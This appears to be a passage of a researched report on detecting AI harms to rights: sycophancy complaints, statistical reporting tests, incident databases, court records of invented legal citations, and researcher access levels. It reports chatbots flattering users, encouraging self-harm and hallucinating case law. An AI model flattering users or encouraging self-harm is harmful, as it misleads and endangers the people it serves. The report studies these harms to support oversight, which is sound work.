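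The ratings therefore conflicted with the complaints. Sharma and colleagues found the same weakness in ratings of Claude. People who complained online explained what was wrong with an answer and often showed the conversation. OpenAI mentions both user feedback and its own monitoring, so it is uncertain how much these posts contributed to the decision. Dai and colleagues consider them essential.

### Faults that do not go viral

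Sycophancy was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone and users could easily produce funny or alarming examples. Likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many people agreed that there was a problem. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious flaws affect only a few people or do not make an entertaining post.

Three less conspicuous technical errors affecting Anthropic's Claude models took longer to find. From early August 2025, they lowered the quality of some answers, for example by sending requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation. The symptoms differed between platforms, and Anthropic identified the causes only after numerous user reports, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality*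 (2025), shows that the company announced on 12 September that it had found them. These errors affected quality, not rights, but an error that made Claude slightly less fair to some users would have been at least as hard to recognise.

Slow changes in how people use a model are even harder to notice. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,154 posts from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The researchers then ran a statistical test on the posts in chronological order. The test would have flagged the therapy posts on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged such effects.

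This result benefits from hindsight, because the researchers chose to track therapy knowing it had become important. Their earliest set of topic categories produced no alarm. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set one off at about the same time as the therapy posts, and an analyst in 2024 might not have known which alarm deserved attention.

Forum posts are also a poor guide to how common an effect is. A usage study by OpenAI and academic economists found that about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet in the Reddit study, at least 30% of complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its August 2025 release involved emotional attachment or support. People post about what strikes them as new or upsetting, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

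### Aggregated individual reporting

To depend less on luck, Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a permanent system, called aggregated individual reporting, in which people describe bad experiences with one specific AI system and an administrator looks for patterns in the reports over time. As of the June 2026 version of their proposal, they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. News-based catalogues of AI incidents cover events involving any AI system, so nobody can use them to work out how one model treats different people.

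The administrator first decides who may report. For a chatbot, this could be only its users, or their families as well. A system meant to protect rights also has to accept reports from affected third parties, such as patients whose doctor uses a model to write up appointments.

What can be done about the reports depends on who runs the reporting system. A developer knows when it changed the model and can withdraw a faulty version, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. A deployer, such as a hospital, can change its staff's instructions and put pressure on its supplier. An outside body has only the reports as evidence and must rely on publicity or the courts. It may also run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised as an outside audit tool, no longer exists.

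The administrator then needs a method for combining reports and a rule for acting on the result. To look for a known type of harm, such as discrimination, it can use a statistical test. If it does not know what to expect, it can group similar free-text descriptions, as a hospital system did with doctors' comments on an AI note-taking tool. Deciding in advance which result will trigger an investigation or a withdrawal makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome finding.

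### Vaccine reporting as a model

The United States has collected reports of vaccine side effects in this way for decades. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two federal health agencies, takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Officials look for illnesses that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate. They do not treat a single report as proof that a vaccine caused an illness.

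The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. The customer may get an answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together. Academics have found worrying trends in the same data, so the two agencies' results differ because they set out to do different things with their reports.

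Even when reports provide good evidence of a problem, a company may not say whether it acted on them. The Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

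### A test for groups that report too often

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding groups that suffer disproportionate harm. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system or are subject to its decisions. If people over 60 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but send 30% of the complaints, the bank may be treating them worse.

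Let *m*₀ be the group's share of users and *m* its long-run share of reports. The administrator chooses a factor β, usually above 1, by which a group may be over-represented before it raises an alarm. For each group, the test compares two hypotheses:

- H₀: *m* ≤ β*m*₀ (the group's share of reports is within the limit)
- H₁: *m* > β*m*₀ (the group's share of reports is above the limit)

The evidence against H₀, *w*, starts at zero. When report number *t* arrives, let *x*ₜ be 1 if it comes from a member of the group and 0 if it does not. The administrator updates the evidence:

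*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁ + ln(1 + λₜ(*x*ₜ − β*m*₀)).

The quantity λₜ, between 0 and 1, is the stake, and it sets how strongly the next report will move the evidence. The administrator calculates it from earlier reports, before seeing the new one. It flags the group as soon as *w*ₜ reaches

ln(number of groups / α),

where α is the acceptable probability of ever wrongly flagging any group. If reports keep coming and a group's share really is above the limit, the test will eventually flag it.

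### Why the administrator can check after every report

An administrator that ran an ordinary statistical test every day and stopped at the first significant result would raise far too many false alarms. The usual 5% error rate applies to a single test, and each repeat as the data come in adds another chance of a false alarm.

Dai and colleagues avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets against H₀. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group. The gambler's money at any time is e raised to the power *w*ₜ. Suppose β*m*₀ is 0.15 and the stake is 1. A report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group sends exactly 15% of reports, the average multiplier is

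0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.

The game is then fair, and if the group sends fewer reports, the gambler loses on average. The gambler cannot expect to profit in either case, whatever the stakes.

This limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck. If the chance of ever reaching $400 were greater than 1 in 400, the gambler could plan to stop there and expect to finish with more than the original $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance is therefore at most 1 in 400, however long the game lasts. This is an example of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

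With 20 groups and α = 0.05, the alarm sounds for a group when its gambler reaches 20 / 0.05 = $400. Each group within the limit has at most a 1 in 400 chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm across all 20 is at most 5%. The administrator can check after every report and stop at any time without raising that chance. The guarantee covers only mistakes about a group's share of reports, not whether the reports are true.

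### A worked example

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users and sends 30% of the reports. The administrator tests 20 groups with β = 1.5, α = 0.05 and a fixed stake of 1. The limit β*m*₀ is then 15%, and the alarm sounds at ln 400 = 5.99.

| Source of the report | Change in the evidence | Share of reports | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | ln 1.85 = +0.615 | 30% | +0.185 |
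| Anyone else | ln 0.85 = −0.163 | 70% | −0.114 |
| **All reports** | | **100%** | **+0.071** |

The evidence grows by about 0.071 per report, so it reaches 5.99 after roughly 85 reports, about 25 of them from the group. Chance can make the alarm come earlier or later. The full method takes somewhat longer, because it starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it as reports arrive. If the group had sent only 10% of the reports, in line with its share of users, the evidence would have fallen by about 0.085 per report.

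Testing more groups delays the alarm only a little. With 200 groups instead of 20, the threshold rises to 8.29 and the alarm comes after about 117 reports. The administrator can therefore test many combinations of age, sex and ethnicity without guessing in advance which group is being harmed. The administrator can also define groups by model version or language, much as health officials might compare vaccine batches.

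The test cannot detect a harm that affects every group equally, such as a model giving users the wrong appeal deadline. Reports of it would rise while each group's share stayed the same. To find such a harm, the administrator has to compare the number of reports with the number from an earlier period or with an expected rate, as VAERS does.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in the order VAERS received them and compared 29 groups, defined by age and sex, with national vaccination figures. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Researchers later confirmed that young men were at the highest risk.

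The test might have found the pattern sooner than the researchers did, but it would have depended on their work. Dai and colleagues looked only at myocarditis, and an official in early 2021 would have singled out that condition only after reading doctors' accounts of individual cases.

Mortgages were a harder test because nobody had collected reports. The researchers took US data on 2019 applications to three of the largest lenders and simulated complaints from people refused a loan. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Journalists at The Markup had already found racial disparities in the full national data. The simulation covered 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, again with α = 0.1. The table shows the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings of the reports. Relative risk is the first flagged group's true rate of harm divided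 by the rate for everyone.

| Who is most likely to report a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with the weakest finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

On average, the first group flagged suffered at least 65% more harm than the population as a whole, even when people with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 required 11 to 26 times as many reports, and one of the 100 runs in the top row had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports. A lender that receives a few hundred complaints a year could use only a low β.

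A simpler test based on an approximation was much faster, sometimes needing only 60 reports on average, but less reliable. In one setting with β = 1.6, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

The simulated applicants' willingness to complain depended only on their finances, so the experiment did not cover communities whose members distrust officials and stay silent whatever their income.

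### From reports to harm

A group can send too many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members are readier to complain. The two explanations combine in a simple equation:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting.

Relative reporting is the number of reports per case of harm in the group, divided by the same ratio for everyone. False reports from the group also raise it, because they are included in the count. If relative reporting is at most *b*, an alarm at factor β means that the relative risk is at least β/*b*.

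In the worked example, β is 1.5. If the administrator is confident that no group over-reports by more than 1.25 times, the relative risk is at least 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, so the group suffers at least 20% more harm than average. If a group might over-report twofold, the minimum is 0.75. The group could then be suffering less harm than average, so the alarm does not establish that it suffers more.

The administrator can retest the same reports with a higher β without invalidating the test. With β = 2.4, an alarm would imply a relative risk of at least 1.2 even if the group over-reported twofold. But the limit would rise to 24%, much closer to the group's actual 30%, so the alarm would take about 640 reports even with the best fixed stake. That is more than seven times as many as the same conclusion would take if the administrator knew how people report.

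Under-reporting does less damage if it is equal across groups. If one in a hundred harmed people reports in every group, each group's share of the reports stays the same and the test still works, but more slowly. At that rate, 85 reports, if all were true, would represent about 8,500 harmed people.

Unequal under-reporting can completely hide a group's higher rate of harm. Suppose a group is harmed at twice the average rate, but its members are half as likely as the average user to report harm, perhaps because the form is only in English or because they fear for their immigration status. The group's share of reports then equals its share of users, so the reports show no disparity. The administrator therefore cannot conclude that the system is fair because no alarm was raised.

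Studies of other public reporting systems have found that groups report at different rates, but Dai and colleagues give no such rates for AI. An administrator could estimate them by contacting a random sample of people subject to the system's decisions and asking what happened to them and whether they reported it. If 6% of harmed people in a group had reported, compared with 4% of all harmed people, *b* would be about 1.5, leaving false reports aside. The estimate can go out of date, because announcing that a group is over-represented may prompt more of its members to come forward, which would raise their share of reports even if the system had not changed.

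The test also depends on an accurate figure for the group's share of users. If the group in the example made up 15% of users instead of 10%, it would reach the test's limit even with ordinary risk. US lenders publish data on their applicants, but chatbot developers usually lack such figures for their users. The test is therefore better suited to a bank, employer or benefits office that uses a model than to the model's users as a whole.

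### False reports and unaware victims

A small campaign of false reports can make a model appear to discriminate. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and sends 10 of 100 genuine reports. If activists or pranksters pose as members of the group and add 29 false reports, its share rises to 39 out of 129, or 30%. The test's guarantee does not cover this case, because the group really is over-represented in the reports.

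The administrator can check a random sample of reports against letters or transcripts, limit each case to one report, and rerun the test without reports that arrived in a sudden burst. Strict identity checks would stop more false reports but would also deter people who fear retaliation. A burst may also be genuine. If a trade union urges its members to report unfair shift schedules, their reports may all be true but still make the gap between their treatment and other people's look larger than it is.

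Other people, such as rejected job applicants, never report because they do not know a model was involved. Sidhu and colleagues argue that reports from the people affected are the only way to find some incidents with diffuse effects. This holds for harms people can notice, such as a false statement in a letter, but such reports do not help find a harm that looks like an ordinary rejection.

Deployers could tell people when a model has played a part in a decision and include a link for reports. The administrator could also accept reports about any suspicious decision and then check whether a model was involved. Neither measure would reveal the lost interviews in the earlier CV screening example, where applicants with certain names got interviews 9% of the time instead of 10%. Even if every rejected applicant reported, 91% of that group would report compared with 90% of others, so the group's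 share of reports would exceed its share of applicants by only about 1%, far below any practical β.

### Designing a usable form

Someone who has just lost a benefit will not fill in a technical questionnaire. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that a first report ask only for what the person can reasonably provide, with further details to follow if necessary. They also want people to mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown, so that a guessed date can be distinguished from one copied from a letter.

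The following questions would cover the needs of both the person reporting and the test.

| Question | Type of answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Which product or organisation was involved? | List, with "don't know" | Linking the report to one system |
| Did you use the system, or did someone else use it in a matter that affected you? | Choice | Separating users from affected third parties |
| Why do you think AI was involved? | "I was told", "I suspect it" or "I don't know" | Choosing cases to check with the deployer |
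| What happened, and what did it lead to? | Free text | Finding unexpected problems; telling a bad answer from an actual loss |
| When did it happen? | Date, marked as known or estimated, or "don't know" | Matching the report to a version of the model |
| Do you have a transcript, letter or case number? | Optional | Checking the account; removing duplicates |
| Which of these groups do you belong to? | Optional list | Testing for unequal harm |

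The second question matters because many forms leave out third parties. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for incident reports focuses narrowly on users in its question about who was affected, whereas the template from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also covers groups such as children and trade unions. Those templates are mainly for organisations, and there has been little work on helping members of the public with limited technical knowledge to report.

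The form should be available in the languages that affected people speak, and by telephone for those who cannot use it online. A chatbot can offer the form beside each answer and let users attach the conversation. Each person who files a report should receive a number so that they can add to it later, for example when an appeal is decided. The administrator should store reports in a machine-readable format so that software can sort old ones again when a new problem is discovered.

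The groups listed on the form must match the categories in the figures for all users or applicants. If the form offers "Asian" but the bank's records distinguish Indian from Chinese applicants, the administrator cannot compare shares for those two groups. Some people will leave the question blank, and they may differ from those who answer. A cautious administrator can count every blank as coming from outside the group being tested. This can delay or prevent an alarm, but it ensures that missing answers cannot cause one.

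## Using incident databases and court records

Individual reports about one system are useful only if somebody collects them. Incident databases that anyone can search for free already exist. They consist mostly of events that made the news. For due process, where the harm lies in a decision rather than a chat, court records are often more useful because a judge has already examined what happened.

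### How three databases collect their entries

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on volunteers who send in news articles and, less often, legal filings, academic papers or social media posts. Human editors decide whether a submission describes a new incident, meaning an event in which AI allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. With so few regular contributors, the total can change because some get busier or lose interest.

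The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* takes groups of related articles from a news platform and uses a language model to sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. An incident has led to harm, directly or indirectly, while a hazard could plausibly do so. In early December 2026, nine of the twelve newest entries were hazards. One of them covered interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could cause human extinction.

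The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so it can't confirm a trend in that database. The initiative's researchers report that the labels match expert consensus about as well as two experts match each other, but the initiative has not finished a systematic validation study.

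| Database | Latest count | Who finds the events | Who classifies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026; the numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November | Volunteers | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | Software that groups news articles | A language model |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 incidents | The AI Incident Database's volunteers | A language model |

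The databases' labels do not correspond to the four rights. The OECD monitor has one harm type for all "human or fundamental rights", and the model that labels its incidents applies it unevenly. The model applied it to an attack that exposed an internet provider's customer data, but not to a breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations. The MIT tracker has categories for discrimination and privacy but none for expression or due process.

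Two studies that use the MIT categories give the nearest available shares. In *RiskNet* (2026), a separate collection of incidents from the news, 5.92% of incidents concerned privacy. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and classified 203 of them (11%) as discrimination or toxic content that affected groups or society. An unfair refusal of benefits would have to go under some other heading, so the totals don't show the share of due process cases.

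### One settlement, two ways of recording it

A copyright settlement shows how a database's collection method affects what it records. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books it had used to train Claude. The OECD monitor has an entry about the settlement dated 2 December 2026, more than a year later, which mentions the Croatian novelist Kristian Novak. The monitor's software matches articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a late story can create a new entry for an old event. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, later lawsuits and fines belong to the original incident, so an editor would add the same article to the existing entry. The MIT tracker would then show that entry once, with labels for its risk and severity.

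Entries also differ greatly in how many people were harmed, but each counts as one incident. Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database is a Taiwanese romance scam whose organisers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 is a crash in Japan in which a driverless bus hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

To measure how far the collections overlap, Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, another hand-edited repository, after removing OECD entries that described no actual harm. Of the 9,001 incidents in the merged set, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. Some of these may be duplicates, because the researchers instructed their language model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain. Even so, someone who searches only one database will probably miss many events.

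### What an entry can establish

A single well-documented entry can show that a kind of harm occurs and how it happened. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database published a notice in which Weill Cornell Medicine in New York reported that a radiology research study had used patient data without authorisation. According to the entry, researchers had put the data into AI tools. A developer that tests its model only for leaks of training data would miss privacy losses of this kind.

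The OECD monitor has an entry about South Korean parole records that were online for over a year. People could uncover the masked personal data of 507 individuals with AI tools or simply by copying and pasting. A ministry that reads this entry can check its own documents for the same fault, whether or not the fault is common.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the AI Incident Database's intended users as product managers, risk officers and engineers. Even if the database is incomplete, they can look up earlier failures before launching something similar, and a developer can turn each relevant entry into a test of its own model.

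### Why the counts are not rates

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities:

number of entries = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations or decisions. If the number of entries in an incident database doubles, a model may have become twice as harmful, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may be covering it twice as much.

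The researchers tried to separate these quantities for one question outside the four rights. They asked in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought its support about suicide or self-harm.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times as many |
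| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

The researchers estimate that more people received harmful answers from chatbots, but that each conversation had become safer. Someone who read only the databases would conclude that chatbots had become several times more dangerous. The estimate is fragile because it applies OpenAI's figures about ChatGPT to every chatbot. When the researchers allowed for errors in their inputs, they put the probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew at 59%, and the probability of no clear answer at 32%.

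Some kinds of harm are also more likely than others to become database entries. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that a harm must pass. Someone must be able to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and pass the record to a person who reports it. The database must then collect the report, and the event must fit its definition. Suppose a shocking chatbot answer has an 80% chance of passing each step, and an unfair credit score has a 50% chance. About 26% of the shocking answers will become entries (0.8⁶), compared with 1.6% of the unfair scores (0.5⁶). If the two harms are equally common, the database will contain about 17 times as many shocking answers.

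Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. A journalist, litigant, regulator or platform described the harm in every case, and no entry contained a child's own account. Whether an incident is recorded also depends on where it happens. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents were from the United States and 5.9% from China.

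Official reporting does not yet fill these gaps. EU law requires companies to report certain serious incidents to authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events. Companies seldom volunteer the information. Allmendinger and colleagues compared their 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings that companies must give investors. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not mentioned before or after the event, and companies reported only 33 of the incidents in their filings.

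### Trends and comparisons between models

Even a steady rise in entries is hard to interpret. Atherton reported 108 new incident numbers in the AI Incident Database from November 2025 to January 2026 (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026) and 148 from May to July 2026. This 37% increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more work by volunteers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite distortions. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine. The paper treats under-reporting as probably the larger effect.

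Comparing models is even harder. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet, which owns Google. Both companies have huge numbers of users and attract heavy press coverage, so the totals do not show that their models are worse than other companies' models. The researchers also assign each incident to whoever provided or used the finished product. If a recruitment company builds a biased screening tool on a general-purpose model, the incident counts against the recruitment company, and the model's developer may not appear in the record.

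The definition of a deployer can produce odd results. Allmendinger and colleagues treat anyone who tests a product on the market as its deployer, so their merged data list Stanford academics as deployers of the speech recognition products they tested from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. When two language models labelled the same incidents independently, they agreed well on the type of risk, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, but less consistently on the deployer, at 0.66 to 0.84. The weaker agreement on deployers matters for due process, where the deployer makes the decision.

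### Logging a harm that nobody can see

Some harms affect thousands of people but may be invisible in any one of them. Editors of the AI Incident Database still log these as incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Incident 348, for example, concerns evidence that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. No viewer could easily say that a particular recommendation had harmed them, yet the overall pattern may have damaged public debate. Paeth and colleagues say such entries are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare.

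The opposite problem arises when the victims are known but numerous. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families lost their children to foster care. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the scandal, although an editor could reasonably treat each family as a separate incident. Its editors have proposed linking repeated failures as "variants" of a known incident if the system and causes are the same and the harm is similar. This would suit cases such as a chatbot giving thousands of people the same wrong appeal deadline.

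Incident databases and court records can show a diffuse harm only after someone else has found the pattern. The Stanford study found that speech recognition systems had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. No speaker could have worked out that gap from their own misheard words. The researchers measured it with nearly 20 hours of recordings, and the incident database then recorded their finding as a single incident.

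The 2,000 lost interviews in the earlier example would need similar work before an editor could log them. The entry would also have to give an estimate instead of a story: the number of applicants, the fall in the interview rate, the year and the source of each figure. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a form of question that would keep such entries consistent: how many people in a defined group, exposed in a defined way, suffer a defined harm in a given period? A reader could then weigh the entry as 2,000 interviews rather than as one event. But the researchers accept that when a harm is too diffuse or private for anyone to report, only surveys and companies' own data can measure it.

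### Records that show unfair decisions

Evidence of an unfair decision lies mainly in the records of the decision itself.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Court rulings on fabricated citations | That someone put invented law before a judge, and how the judge responded | Inventions that nobody checked |
| Appeal decisions | Whether the official's reasons survived a review | People who did not appeal; use of AI that nobody mentioned |
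| Ombudsman findings | How an agency handled a case, according to its own files | People who did not complain |
| Documents from lawsuits | The prompt, the answer and the person who approved it | Cases that nobody could afford to bring |

All four depend on someone noticing or disclosing the use of AI. If a caseworker lets a chatbot summarise an asylum interview and then signs the summary, the appeal judge may have no sign that a chatbot was used. The applicant may tell the judge that the summary is wrong without learning why. An agency could prevent this by recording in each file whether staff used a model, for what purpose and with what prompt.

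A criminal case in England shows how far court records can trace a model's output. According to the Guardian's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a police officer investigating a serious assault uploaded a transcript of the mother's interviews to Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The officer wanted a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone, and asked Copilot "to achieve the highest sentence" and to make a judge weep.

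The offender later applied to challenge a four-year sentence. The Court of Appeal dismissed the application, but the judges said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The case came to wider attention because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, searched published judgments for problems with AI and shared the results with the Guardian. The record includes the prompt, the statement and the sentence, but it does not show that the sentence would have been shorter without Copilot. The case therefore documents a bad procedure but does not show that the offender was denied a fair hearing.

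ChatGPT generated rationales for cancelling US humanities grants, but a scholar whose termination letter mentioned only a new direction could not respond to them. The scholar could not explain, for instance, that a collection of Jewish fiction was not a diversity programme. A lawsuit revealed the prompt and the spreadsheets; without it, an outsider would have seen only an agency changing its priorities.

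### Court records of fabricated citations

The largest body of evidence on AI in court concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In legal work these are often citations of cases that do not exist. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin collects rulings from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He generally leaves out cases in which one side only accused the other of doing so.

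The database grew from 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. That is plausible, but a delay in finding recent rulings would also make the latest quarters look low.

The number of cases the database lists for each country partly reflects how easy court records are to obtain there. Vaquill (2026) reported that 1,492 of the database's 2,184 cases in October 2026 came from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is strongest there because court information is more accessible. A country may have few entries because its lawyers are careful or because it publishes few judgments.

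*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a smaller collection that includes suspected and disputed cases. Matthew Lee, a barrister, provisionally classifies 64% of its 100 entries under people without a lawyer and 18% under lawyers and law firms. Employment tribunals account for 24% and the High Court for 17%. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. If judges and opposing lawyers caught half of the invented citations in the High Court but only a tenth of those in employment tribunals, equal numbers of entries would mean five times as many invented citations in the tribunals.

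An entry also does not prove that anyone lost a case unfairly. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin said that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. In a 2023 Australian appeal in Charlotin's database, a man without a lawyer cited authorities that did not exist. The judges found no merit in his grounds when they dismissed the appeal, so the invented cases probably did not decide the outcome. The judges were also not certain that he had used AI. The harm may instead fall on the other side, which has to spend time and money looking for cases that do not exist.

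Court records include only the errors that someone caught. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court, apparently after an AI answer appeared in an internet search. That error became public because the judges learned of it. If two people without lawyers oppose each other in a busy tribunal, perhaps nobody will look up the citations, and an invented precedent could end up in the decision.

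Researchers can calculate an error rate when they know how many questions they asked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading AI legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Researchers cannot calculate such a rate from Charlotin's database because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

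An investigator could estimate how often invented citations reach a court by drawing a random sample of filings and looking up every case they cite. If 6 of 300 filings contained an invented case, the rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. This method works even if nobody admits to using a chatbot, although it can't distinguish a model's invention from a person's. Benefit refusals and police statements are harder to check this way, because the investigator needs the file behind each decision and the agency holds it.

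## Giving outside researchers access

Academics and journalists who want to check a developer's claims usually have to rely on whatever access the developer gives them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines the three kinds of access that evaluators commonly describe. With black-box access, an investigator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds records such as logs and system prompts, and white-box access adds the weights and training data. Most outside evaluations are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

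### Five levels of access

For questions about rights, a finer division of types of access is more useful. For example, an ordinary account and a developer interface both give black-box access, but the same model may answer differently through each.

| Access | Rights questions it can answer | Cost to privacy | Cost to security | Cost in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | Does the finished product refuse lawful questions or treat invented users unequally? | None for real users | Almost none, since anyone can sign up | Subscriptions and many hours of work |
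| Developer interface | The same questions on a larger scale, including small gaps between groups | None for real users | Bulk requests can help someone copy or attack the model | A fee for each request |
| Published aggregate statistics | How often do users raise a subject or meet a refusal? | Low, unless groups are very small | Low | Little for readers; the developer pays for the analysis |
| Samples of logs in a secure setting | How often do real users meet a leak or a wrong answer, and is the developer's own count right? | High, because strangers read private conversations | A copy of the logs could leak | Secure premises, vetted staff and weeks of work |
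| Model internals | Does the model conceal something, or does the developer show evaluators different answers? | The model may reveal personal data from its training | Thieves could obtain the weights | Specialists and powerful hardware |

For studying due process, access to the deployer's records is often the most useful, since the deployer may hold its own prompts, system prompts and logs. The levels of access described above don't show how a deployer such as a benefits office reached a decision.

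Researchers who use ordinary accounts can see what the public gets, including unannounced changes. In September and October 2025, researchers for States United's *AI and Elections* collected 497 answers to voters' questions from Google AI and ChatGPT in six US states. Around 2 February 2026, Google AI began replacing written summaries with bare lists of links, apparently more often for elections than for other subjects. The researchers could date the change but could not tell how many voters it affected.

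The developer interface, or API, lets software send requests to the model. According to Fortune (2025), MIT researchers studied 16 million answers about elections, far more than a team could collect by typing in each question. If each answer cost a tenth of a cent, 16 million would cost $16,000.

Aggregate statistics show what real users do, but the developer chooses what to measure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for, which is roughly one election conversation in 50. The smaller share is imprecise because 0.01% of 250,000 is only 25 conversations, and a count of 25 is compatible with a true figure from about 16 to 37.

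On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People asked for help choosing much more often for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. Outside researchers can't tell from these figures whether Spanish speakers got worse answers than English speakers.

Outside reviewers could use samples of a developer's logs to check its classifier against the original conversations. This check would have made Anthropic's estimate of severe reality distortion much more reliable. The reviewers could work in a clean room, which is an isolated environment for analysing sensitive material. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this safeguard and a second one, clean teams, whose members see the material but take no part in competitive decisions.

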